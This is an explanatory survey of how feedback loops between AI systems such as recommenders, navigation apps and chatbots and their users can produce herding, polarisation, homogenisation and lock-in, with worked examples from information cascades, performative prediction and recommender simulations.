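# How feedback between AI systems and human populations produces coordination, herding and polarisation

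## How an AI system and its users form a feedback loop

An AI system used by many people forms a feedback loop with them when its output changes what they do and what they do changes its later output. For example, a video site recommends films, people watch some of them, and the site uses the viewing figures to choose what to recommend next. The effects that interest researchers appear mostly across whole populations. Opinions may converge or split into camps, buyers may crowd onto a few products, and drivers may swing from one road to another. Research on these effects draws on computer science, economics, sociology and the physics of complex systems, and some of its central theory is decades older than the systems researchers now apply it to.

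### The parts of the loop

One example is a video site with a recommender, a program that picks videos for each user and learns from their clicks. The recommender outputs a list of videos, the user responds by clicking on one, and the site logs the click. The site later retrains the recommender on the log, and the new version produces the next list. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as potentially endless, since every round of training uses choices that earlier recommendations influenced.

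Suppose viewers like two documentaries equally well, but by chance one starts with 12 clicks and the other with 10. The recommender puts whichever has more recorded clicks at the top of the page, where a video draws 20 clicks a day, and the other below it, where a video draws 10. The totals are 32 and 20 after one day, and 52 and 30 after two. The lead has grown from 2 to 22 because of the videos' positions on the page, with no change in viewers' taste. An engineer who reads the log as a record of taste will wrongly conclude that viewers clearly prefer the first documentary.

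A feedback loop can form even when the people who respond to an AI system's output are not the people it concerns. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a Chicago police system that ranked residents partly by their earlier contact with the police. Officers followed the ranking, and their patrols produced new contacts, which moved the residents involved further up the list.

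### Three routes back

Most descriptions of the feedback loop assume that it runs through retraining. Retraining can be slow, and outsiders seldom know how often a platform does it. It can also form a loop with a single user, as when a predictive keyboard suggests words, the user accepts some, and the keyboard adapts to the resulting messages.

Showing users other people's choices live can create a feedback loop without any retraining. On a site that ranks posts by votes, every vote changes the front page, though the ranking formula stays the same. Matias and Wright recount that in 2014 Reddit users clicked and voted on stolen intimate photographs of an actor, and the ranking then showed the pictures to still more people. Such a vote count is an endogenous signal, meaning information that the population's own earlier choices produced. The Music Lab experiment tested how such counts affected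 real listeners.

Users' responses can also feed back to the system through changed conditions, such as prices or congestion. A navigation service recommends a fast road, drivers take it, and the road slows down. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps directed drivers off jammed highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, and Pedreschi and colleagues report that people there could not get out of their driveways. This kind of feedback does not require anyone to change their opinion or copy another driver. A travel-time forecast that shifts traffic is also an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it forecasts.

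Researchers define feedback differently. Matias and Wright define it as people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithm without further work by engineers, which fits a vote-driven ranking better than a model that a team retrains by hand. Pedreschi and colleagues centre their definition on retraining. The wider definition, which covers all three routes, is more useful here because a population can herd or split whether or not anyone has changed the model.

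### Positive and negative feedback

Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, and negative feedback counteracts it. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, so the documentary's growing lead and a market panic are both examples of positive feedback.

Let *d* be the deviation from some balance, for instance the number of drivers by which road A exceeds an even split. Let *g* be the feedback, the change in *d* for each unit of *d* after one turn of the loop. Then

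*d*(next) = (1 + *g*) × *d*(now).

If 600 drivers start on road A and 400 on an equally good road B, the deviation from an even split, *d*, is 100. With *g* = +0.5, the deviation grows to 150 and then 225. With *g* = −0.5, it shrinks to 50 and then 25, and the roads settle at an even split. With *g* = −1.5, it goes to −50 and then +25, so the correction overshoots but the swings die away. With *g* = −2.5, it goes to −150 and then +225, and the swings grow until one road has no drivers left. Negative feedback therefore steadies a population only if the response is small enough. A navigation service can easily exceed that limit because it gives similar advice to everyone with the same origin and destination, and may base that advice on outdated travel times.

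Feedback that returns by the same route can either dampen or amplify the behaviour that produced it. Congestion pushes drivers away from a crowded road, but a falling price can lead to more selling. When people sell quickly, trading algorithms can react by selling too. Matias and Wright give the example of the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which investors lost billions of dollars within minutes.

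### What can happen to a population

Coordination means that choices become aligned or mutually dependent, even if nobody intends it or the result is bad. Aligned choices need not be identical. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) count keeping away from a crowd as a coordination problem, as well as driving on the same side of the road. Herding is the narrower case in which people follow others' choices and give less weight to their own information or judgement.

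Polarisation is the movement of opinions or behaviour into separate groups, and hostility between those groups is called affective polarisation. Because polarisation is a change, researchers need a measurement from before the loop began. Matias and Wright point out that political division in the United States predates the algorithms that people now blame for it.

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a population, and it can occur even as each person's own choices become more varied. Suppose four listeners each play a different artist, and a recommender then leads all four to play the same two artists instead. Each listener now hears twice as many artists as before, but the group hears half as many. Pedreschi and colleagues describe this pattern in online retail, where "people who bought this also bought that" recommenders may increase the variety of what each customer buys while reducing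 variety across all customers.

Lock-in is a state in which a belief or choice stays dominant because the loop keeps reinforcing it, even against contrary evidence.

The following table gives invented opinions for six people, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour), and three possible results after they all use the same system for a time.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Finn | Mean | Standard deviation |
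|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Converged | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Split | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Same spread | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The mean is 0.50 in every row, so a survey that reports only the average would show no effect in any of them. In the last row, every person's opinion has shifted by 0.2, but the distribution of opinions across the population is unchanged. Evidence that a system changes individuals' opinions therefore doesn't show whether the population is converging or polarising.

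### The information cascade

Rational people can herd, as Banerjee (1992) showed in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their private evidence because earlier choices outweigh it.

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol choose in turn between two options, each equally likely to be the better one. Each person has an independent private signal, a hint that is right with some fixed probability (say 2/3). They see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

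Ann has only her own signal and follows it, so Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, others can infer his signal from his choice too. Suppose Ann and Bob both chose option A. Carol counts two signals for A. Even if hers favours B, A leads by two signals to one, and the odds are still two to one that A is better. She therefore chooses A whatever her signal is. The next person learns nothing from her choice, so he faces the same evidence as she did and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in Ann's position.

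The chance that a pair agrees on the right option is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong one is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the pair disagrees and the process restarts with the next pair. The share of cascades that start on the wrong option is therefore (1/9) ÷ (5/9) = 1/5, and on average a cascade starts after 3.6 people have chosen. The share of wrong cascades depends on the tie rule. In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an undecided person tosses a coin, and with the same signals, a wrong cascade then occurs in 2/7 of cases.

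An error rate of one in five is better than the one in three that a person would have alone, so following is sensible for each individual. But if 101 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Banerjee attributes this loss to an externality. Each person who joins the crowd harms those who choose later by withholding her own information. In his example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, with a very slight prior reason to favour restaurant A. Ninety-nine have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first, and all 100 end up at A. He describes the externality as positive feedback, and he finds that a large enough population may gain if the first few people have to choose without seeing what anyone else chose.

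Cascades are also fragile, unlike lock-in, because the thousandth follower relies on the same two signals as the third. One opposing public announcement, as reliable as a single private signal, is enough to break the cascade by leading the next person with a contrary signal to act on their own signal. Where people conform because of sanctions, or because a product is worth more when others use it, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch expect the bandwagon to become harder to break the longer it lasts. A recommender that keeps adding exposure to whatever is already popular seems closer to this kind of bandwagon than to a cascade.

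Herding can arise among rational people in the model, but this does not establish that the users of any particular platform are in a cascade. Uniform behaviour is weak evidence of a cascade, because people who could see every signal would also end up making the same, correct choice.

### Influence, shared reliance and a closed loop

Influence, shared reliance and feedback are easy to confuse, and road navigation involves all three. A driver who turns left because her phone recommends it is influenced by an AI system. If ten thousand drivers use the same service, they share a reliance on it and may make similar choices, or the same mistakes, even if the service never receives data about what they do. A feedback loop forms only when the traffic they cause enters the data behind the next recommendation.

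An experimenter can test for a feedback loop by cutting the return link and seeing whether the outcome changes. This could mean freezing the model, hiding the vote counts or holding travel times constant. If the population still converges to the same degree, influence or shared reliance is enough to explain the convergence.

Feedback loops can also form among AI agents, programs that act towards a goal with little human supervision. One agent's message or trade becomes another's input without a person having to respond in between. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, note that trading algorithms react to events and to one another before any human trader can, and they list flash crashes among the unintended results. Agents may also be less independent than the cascade arithmetic assumes. Two agents that run on the same model (an instance of monoculture) can share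 their errors. In the extreme case, where both always receive the same signal, a matching pair is wrong one time in three, as often as a single agent. A follower who takes the pair for two independent opinions will still copy it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, observe that earlier models of human-AI populations typically treat the artificial agents as independent of each other.

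People and agents in a mixed population influence one another. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a cryptocurrency marketplace where traders herd after a bot buys. They add that merely suspecting that bots are present can change how people behave towards each other.

### Where the field came from

In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues proposed "machine behaviour" as a field modelled on the study of animal behaviour. They wanted researchers to observe algorithms in their surroundings and to study single machines, groups of machines, and "hybrid" systems of machines and people. Pedreschi and colleagues made the feedback loop in hybrid systems a subject of study in its own right, under the name human-AI coevolution. They argued that AI researchers examined machines in isolation, while complexity scientists had the tools to study collective effects but knew little about how recommenders alter them. Han and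 colleagues have since widened the agenda to include the tasks that people delegate to AI, the language in which chatbots frame decisions, and regulation that evolves alongside the technology. They list the link between short experiments and long-run dynamics as an open question.

These groups' interests overlap less than one might expect. Pedreschi and colleagues concentrate on recommenders on very large platforms, whereas Tsvetkova and colleagues exclude recommenders, which they treat as infrastructure, and study bots that act on their own.

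A lack of suitable data is still the main obstacle to studying the feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to observe a closed loop, researchers must record at every turn what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the operator retrained the system on those reactions. The data sets available to outside researchers typically contain users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them. Researchers have therefore described the loop with theoretical models and used the available data mainly to check those models.

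## Mathematical models of one system and a responding population

The simplest models of the feedback loop contain one AI system and one population that responds to it. They omit most of the complexity of human behaviour, but they give exact conditions under which the loop settles, oscillates or diverges. In performative prediction, an operator keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model has influenced. In the lock-in model, an AI adviser keeps learning the beliefs of the people it advises.

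### Performative prediction

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce a mathematical framework for predictions that change what they predict. In their framework, the distribution of the data depends on which model the operator picks, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution is fixed.

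Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A function D, the distribution map, assigns to each θ the data D(θ) that people produce once the operator has deployed that model. The loss is a measure of how wrong the model is on one case, for instance the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

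PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ).

The problem is hard because θ appears twice, so changing it changes both the forecasts and the outcomes that count as correct. The operator also usually doesn't know D.

In practice operators retrain the model on the data that its own deployment produced:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(now)).

The data stay fixed during each fit, so the operator never has to know D. A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither property implies the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that one round of retraining is enough to check stability. Confirming optimality would require knowing how every other possible model would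 perform on the data it would produce.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly people respond to a change in the model, and on how strongly the fitted model responds to a change in the data.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions of data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between distributions is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Two other constants describe the loss used to fit the model. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large γ keeps the best model from moving far when the data change. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast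 the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below one, so the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model.

One of their counterexamples reduces this to arithmetic. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ and the loss is the squared error. Then β = γ, so the condition is simply ε < 1, and each retraining gives θ(next) = 1 + ε × θ(now). Starting from 0:

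- With ε = 0.5, retraining gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2.
- With ε = 1, it adds 1 every round, and no stable model exists.
- With ε = 1.5, it gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and grows without limit. A stable model does exist, at −2, but retraining moves away from it.

These cases follow the feedback rule from the previous section, with ε in place of 1 + *g*. The rule also covers self-defeating predictions. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, retraining gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, swinging further each time around a stable model at 0.4.

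A sudden response can prevent convergence in another way. Suppose the model forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much as drivers might if they all left whichever road a forecast described as busy. No model is stable. The performatively optimal forecast is ½, and its error is always ½.

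Even when a model influences people only weakly, retraining may never settle if a small change in the data can greatly change the best fit. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ and so has no curvature. The best fit is then always at one end of the allowed range, and the slightest change in the data can move it to the other end. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

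Dropping any one of the condition's assumptions allows a counterexample, but a particular system may still settle when it violates the condition. Perdomo and colleagues tested this on credit records for 18,357 people. They simulated applicants who could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without changing whether they would default. Full retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity but did not converge at high sensitivity. They also tried a slower method that takes one small step towards the best fit in each round. It converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities they tested met the theoretical condition for that method.

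### A worked example with two groups

Convergence usually helps the operator, who no longer has to keep adjusting the system as the population changes. An example in the same paper, about predicting a biased coin, shows why convergence doesn't necessarily benefit the population.

People belong to one of two groups, X = +1 or X = −1. The chance of an outcome, such as repaying a loan, is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model's forecast is ½ + θX. Here μ sets the difference between the groups that would exist without any model, and ε sets how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay without the model's influence.

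Retraining fits the forecast to the repayment rates the operator has just observed, so θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2 × θ(now). If the operator starts by forecasting ½ for everyone (θ = 0), retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performatively optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | Forecasts for the two groups | Actual rates | Gap between the groups | Performative risk |
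|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (start) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.2 (first retraining) | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 and 0.167 | 0.767 and 0.233 | 0.533 | 0.1833 |

A stable and accurate model can still have driven two groups apart. Here the gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, and the model caused the extra ten. An auditor who compared the stable model's forecasts with the actual rates would find nothing wrong, because they match exactly. The auditor could not detect the model's effect from the latest data, because those data come from people who are already responding to the model.

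The optimal model widens the gap further. Squared error depends on the distance between the forecast and the true rate, and on the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest when the rate is ½. At θ = 0.333 the forecasts overshoot the rates, which adds about 0.004 to the risk. But the more extreme forecasts also push the rates towards 0 and 1, where outcomes are easier to predict, and this lowers the risk by about 0.009. An operator who replaced ordinary retraining with a search for the lowest performative risk would therefore improve the score slightly while making the population more divided.

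Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models lie close together, and that the maximum distance between them shrinks as ε does. This is reassuring about prediction error but not about the gap, which the stable and optimal models both widen here.

Predictions can also narrow a gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. In the coin example, this corresponds to a negative ε. With ε = −0.2, the stable model is 0.167 and the gap falls from 40 points to about 33. Even here, the optimal model (0.143), which has the lowest performative risk, leaves a wider gap of about 34 points, because help that moves students towards even odds makes their results harder to predict.

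### Strong influence and stable signals

The convergence condition requires the model's influence to be small, which is doubtful for a platform where an item's position largely determines who clicks on it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is large. He splits the expected outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a feedback term, the model's own prediction multiplied by a number *b*. If the model predicts watch time, the stable signal might be a video's quality. The feedback arises because the platform shows videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is high. The coin example has the same form, with the original difference between the groups as the signal and *b* = ε.

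Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. Each round of retraining then gives

prediction(next) = (signal + *b* × prediction(now)) ÷ (1 + δ).

This converges whenever the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength.

Suppose a good video has a signal of 2 minutes, a poor one has a signal of 1 minute, and *b* = 1.5. The platform starts with the wrong predictions, 0 minutes for the good video and 4 for the poor one. Without a penalty, the predictions for the good and poor videos become 2 and 7, then 5 and 11.5, then 9.5 and 18.25, and the poor video stays ahead forever. With a penalty of δ = 3, they become 0.5 and 1.75, then 0.69 and 0.91, then 0.76 and 0.59, and they settle at 0.8 and 0.4. The good video overtakes the poor one in the third round, even though the model's influence is unchanged.

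Retraining recovers the direction of the signal (the ranking and the proportions) but not its size. In the example, people watch the videos for 3.2 and 1.6 minutes, four times the predictions. The loop has corrected the ranking, but it has also widened the gap between the good video and the poor one from the 1 minute that quality alone would produce to 1.6 minutes.

Hardt shows that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works for positive feedback of any strength, though recovery can be slow. He gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality. By his formula, the error in direction then shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so it could take 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

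A more serious limit is that these results hold only when feedback is about equally strong for all items. Suppose the good video gains nothing from prominence (*b* = 0) while the poor one gains a lot (*b* = 0.8). Without a penalty, retraining settles at 2 minutes for the good video and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes for the poor one. Both predictions are accurate, but they rank the poor video above the good one. Hardt notes that with unequal feedback the stable model need not align with the signal. A penalty above 0.6 would restore the right order here, but an operator couldn't know that without knowing both values of *b*.

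His equations can also be used to detect influence that isn't visible in the final data. In the coin example, the first three models were 0, 0.2 and 0.24. Dividing the second change (0.04) by the first (0.2) gives 0.2, which is ε. The operator can then calculate what the repayment rates would be without the model's influence, 70% and 30%. An operator who keeps old versions of a model may be able to measure how much it has influenced people. The method fails if people's response or the signal changes between rounds.

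### An adviser that learns from its users

In performative prediction, an operator replaces the old model with one that fits the new data, whereas people add what they hear to what they already think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this process for a chatbot that learns from its users while advising them, and look for the effect in simulations and chat logs.

Suppose one AI adviser and 100 people, N = 101 agents in total, are estimating the same unknown quantity. In every round, each agent takes a measurement that is noisy but right on average. Each keeps a private average of its own measurements and an aggregate belief that combines this average with what others have reported. Every belief has a precision, a stated level of confidence, and one measurement counts for one unit of precision.

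The people don't talk to each other. They hear only the adviser's aggregate belief, and the adviser hears all of theirs. The adviser counts a fraction λ1 of the precision that each person reports, and each person counts a fraction λ2 of the adviser's. Qiu and colleagues call these fractions trust. In each round,

new precision = number of own measurements so far + trust × precision that others reported in the last round,

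and the new belief is the average of the same sources, weighted by precision.

This would be the correct way to combine the sources if they were independent, but they aren't. When Ada reports a belief, the adviser absorbs it and repeats it as part of its own. Ada takes this as separate confirmation and becomes more confident. She reports her greater confidence to the adviser, which passes it on to everyone, including her, so the same evidence gets counted again each time.

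The threshold follows from tracing one unit of the adviser's confidence. That unit raises the confidence of each of N − 1 people by λ2 units, and the adviser then adds a fraction λ1 of each increase to its own confidence. The unit therefore returns as (N − 1)λ1λ2 units, although nobody has learned anything new. The added confidence dies away if this product is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

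With 100 people, trust of 0.1 in both directions puts the group exactly on the threshold. The table shows the result of running these equations for 100 rounds, in which the adviser and the people take a total of 10,100 measurements.

| Trust in each direction | Units returned per unit of confidence | Adviser's stated precision after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | about 4,800 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | about 27,600 |
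| 0.11 | 1.21 | about 8.3 million |

In the last row, the adviser is as confident as if it had seen over 800 times as many measurements as anyone has taken.

Past the threshold, early noise outweighs later evidence because early measurements have gone around the loop more times. A round trip takes two rounds and, with trust at 0.11, multiplies a measurement's weight by 1.21, or about 1.1 per round. A measurement from round 51 therefore ends up with less than 1% of the weight of one from round 1, though it is just as good. By round 101 a person has made 101 measurements, but she weighs them against about 918,000 units of confidence from the adviser, so her own evidence gets about one part in 9,000 of the weight.

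Qiu and colleagues prove a general version for any network of agents. The condition for lock-in is that the spectral radius of the trust matrix, a table of all the trust values, exceeds 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which confidence grows per round in the long run, here the square root of 1.21, or 1.1.

The published theorem contains a notation error. It uses the symbol for the private average, which implies that this average almost never reaches the truth. This is false because an average of independent, unbiased measurements approaches the truth whatever anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix concerns the error in the aggregate belief, and the theorem makes sense as a claim about that belief. Exactly at the threshold, aggregate beliefs still converge to the truth, but with too much confidence.

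A "false belief" here is any value that isn't exactly right. Past the threshold, the group has zero chance of ending up with exactly the right value, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. With trust at 0.11, the final belief is about as accurate as a plain average over the first 21 rounds, which could be very accurate because each round contains measurements from 100 people. The error becomes serious if the early measurements share a mistake, for instance because everyone read the same wrong report. The first 20 rounds carry about 85% of the final weight, so the group would keep most of that mistake even if every later measurement were free of it.

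People in the lock-in model mistake repetition for evidence, so their belief becomes harder to shift in every round. In an information cascade, by contrast, people know that later followers add no evidence.

### Why the truth wins in one model and loses in the other

In Hardt's model a weak signal eventually overcomes strong feedback, whereas in the lock-in model a steady supply of good measurements fails to. The difference lies in how much weight fresh evidence keeps. Hardt's analysis of language models makes this easy to see. Suppose that developers train each new model on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. With unlimited data and a perfect fit,

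error(next) = (1 − share of fresh data) × error(now).

With a constant fresh share of 10%, the error falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The error still falls toward zero if the share shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the share starts at 10% and halves every round, the sum is only 20%, and about 81% of the original error remains permanently.

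Past its threshold, the lock-in model behaves like that last case. The number of real measurements keeps growing, but their share of the total weight falls roughly exponentially. At the threshold, the share falls only in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The sum of those shares grows without limit, so the model still converges on the truth, but slowly.

Keeping old data also slows the correction. If developers never discard data, and a tenth of what they add each round is fresh, Hardt's formula gives an error proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

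### Which assumptions matter most

**Fixed trust.** Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that differs between people and changes slowly, as long as the total confidence returned per round trip stays above some value greater than 1. In both versions, the adviser's mistakes don't reduce people's trust. If they did, and trust in both directions fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after round 100, the borrowed confidence would shrink by a tenth per round, and real measurements would again carry more than half the weight within about 70 rounds. The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, but in its equations the belief stays locked only while trust stays high.

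Population size matters less than the formula implies. Qiu and colleagues describe the threshold as a relatively weak condition because N − 1 is large for any popular system, but they concede in a footnote that people tend to lower their trust as a group gets bigger. If the adviser averages people's reports instead of adding them up, λ1 becomes 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2. The product then exceeds 1 only if people give the adviser's stated confidence more weight than their own, whatever the population size. Whether more users bring a chatbot closer to lock-in therefore depends on how training weights each user, which Qiu and colleagues assume rather than measure.

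**Unaware users.** Double counting would stop if each side left out of its reports whatever it had learned from the other. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice, because developers treat users' preferences as independent of the model and users regard the chatbot as a neutral third party. Both claims are plausible, but people who partly discount the chatbot's agreement with them in effect lower λ2, and if λ2 is near the threshold, a small reduction is enough to bring it below.

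Performative prediction in its standard form makes nearly the opposite assumption about what people know, allowing them to react to the model's exact parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most settings, since institutions keep their models private and people see only the outputs. They describe later versions in which people must respond identically to any two models with identical outputs.

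Qiu and colleagues' model has no outside source of truth. They name fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people, as forces that could pull a population away from lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are. In their equations, adding a fixed number of measurements per round doesn't move the threshold, which depends only on trust. The extra measurements would improve the early estimate, but later measurements would still lose their weight. To prevent lock-in, outside evidence would have to keep a steady share of the total, as fresh text does in Hardt's example, or lower people's trust in the adviser.

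In the standard form of performative prediction, people's response depends only on the current model. If the bank in the two-group example withdrew its model, repayment rates would return to 70% and 30% at once. But real borrowers who defaulted because of high interest rates would still have the default on their record. The standard framework can therefore describe a gap that lasts while the model is in use, but not one that persists after the model is withdrawn.

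Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version with memory, due to Brown and colleagues, in which the new data depend on both the model and the previous data. The system is then stable only when the population has stopped changing under the model and the model is the best fit to that population. The model can still reach the same result if people adapt slowly. For example, it would still settle at 0.25 if repayment rates moved only halfway to their new level each round. But people may take hours to adjust, as with traffic, or years, as with loans, and an operator who retrains sooner will fit the model to a population that is still changing. Hardt allows the way people respond to the model to change over time. If the feedback always stays below his limit by some margin, the influence of the first model fades, although the system may never settle.

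**People who don't affect each other.** A widely used special case of performative prediction assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the forecast about that person. This excludes imitation and competition for limited help. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a fixed budget can help one student only by giving less to another. The general framework allows such effects, but D gives only the response of the whole population, without showing how people influenced one another to produce it.

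Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured D for a real system. They explain that this would require deploying many different models and recording how people responded to each, which would be very expensive and perhaps unethical. Researchers have instead used artificial data, or real data with an invented response, as in the credit test. The theory gives a precise limit on ε, but no one yet knows whether ε for a given bank or video site is above or below it.

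## Simulations of recommenders and chatbots that learn from their users

The equations of performative prediction treat a whole population as one function that turns a model into data, whereas a simulation models each user separately. A program draws each user's next choice at random according to a stated rule, logs it, and feeds the log back to the AI system. Researchers can give the users different tastes, test real recommendation software and break the feedback loop at any point, which few platforms would let them do with live customers.

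Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt published an early example in 2018, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They concluded that algorithmic confounding, in which a log of users' behaviour mixes their tastes with the recommender's earlier influence on them, makes users more alike and leaves them worse off.

### One month in a simulated shop

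Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and of music listening. They started from real records. The shopping data cover 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than single products. The music data cover 366 users of the site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. They used the first six months of each data set to train and test the recommender, and began the simulation from that point.

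Suppose the records show that a customer bought three items on a certain day. The simulation has her choose three items on that day too. For each one:

- With probability η, the adoption rate, she follows the recommender. It offers a list of 20 items, and the program draws one of them, with higher-scoring items more likely.
- Otherwise she chooses alone from a set of items that she presumably knows about. Of these, 40% are popular with all customers that month, 40% are the items she has bought most often, and 20% are random items she has never bought.

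The program logs each customer's choices. At the end of each month, it retrains the recommender on the log and updates the sets from which customers choose without its help. If η is 0.8, a customer who buys ten items in a month takes about eight of them from the recommender's lists.

Barlacchi and colleagues ran this cycle for 24 months at five adoption rates, from 0 (nobody follows the recommender) to 1 (everybody always does). They tested eight recommenders, six of which learn only from who consumed what. The simplest of these six, ItemKNN, suggests items that often appear alongside items the user already has. Others, such as NeuMF and SpectralCF, use neural networks. The remaining two recommenders, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also use information about the users and the items.

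They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when one item accounts for nearly everything, so a lower figure means more diversity. They calculated an individual coefficient from how often a person had consumed each item in her own history, and a collective coefficient from the total consumption of each item in the catalogue. To see whether users were becoming alike, they divided the number of items that both users in a pair had consumed by the number that at least one had.

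The individual version of the Gini coefficient measures how evenly a person's consumption is spread across the items they consume, regardless of how many there are. A listener who plays two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0. Another who plays one artist seven times and three others once each has a coefficient of 0.45, so he counts as less diverse even though he plays twice as many artists.

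### The diversity paradox

The diversity paradox is the pattern mentioned earlier, in which each person's consumption becomes more diverse while the population's becomes less so. The same group had reported it in October 2025 in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 2,191 Amazon customers. Moving from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Nearly all of this gain in diversity went to medium and heavy buyers. Collective diversity fell with every recommender except NeuMF, by as much as 28%.

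The largest fall came with LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items and raised the average similarity between customers by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, lowered similarity by 33%. Even within one shop, then, the feedback loop can make people more or less alike, depending on the recommender.

The 2026 study adds a second domain and follows individual diversity over time.

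| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher adoption, compared at the end of the run** | | |
| Individual diversity | Slightly higher or mixed | Much higher |
| Collective diversity | Lower, sharply so with some recommenders | Little change |
| Similarity between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |
| **Passage of time at a fixed adoption rate** | | |
| Individual diversity | Falls | Falls |
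| Collective diversity | Falls, then slows | Falls, then slows |
| Similarity between users | Rises | Almost unchanged |

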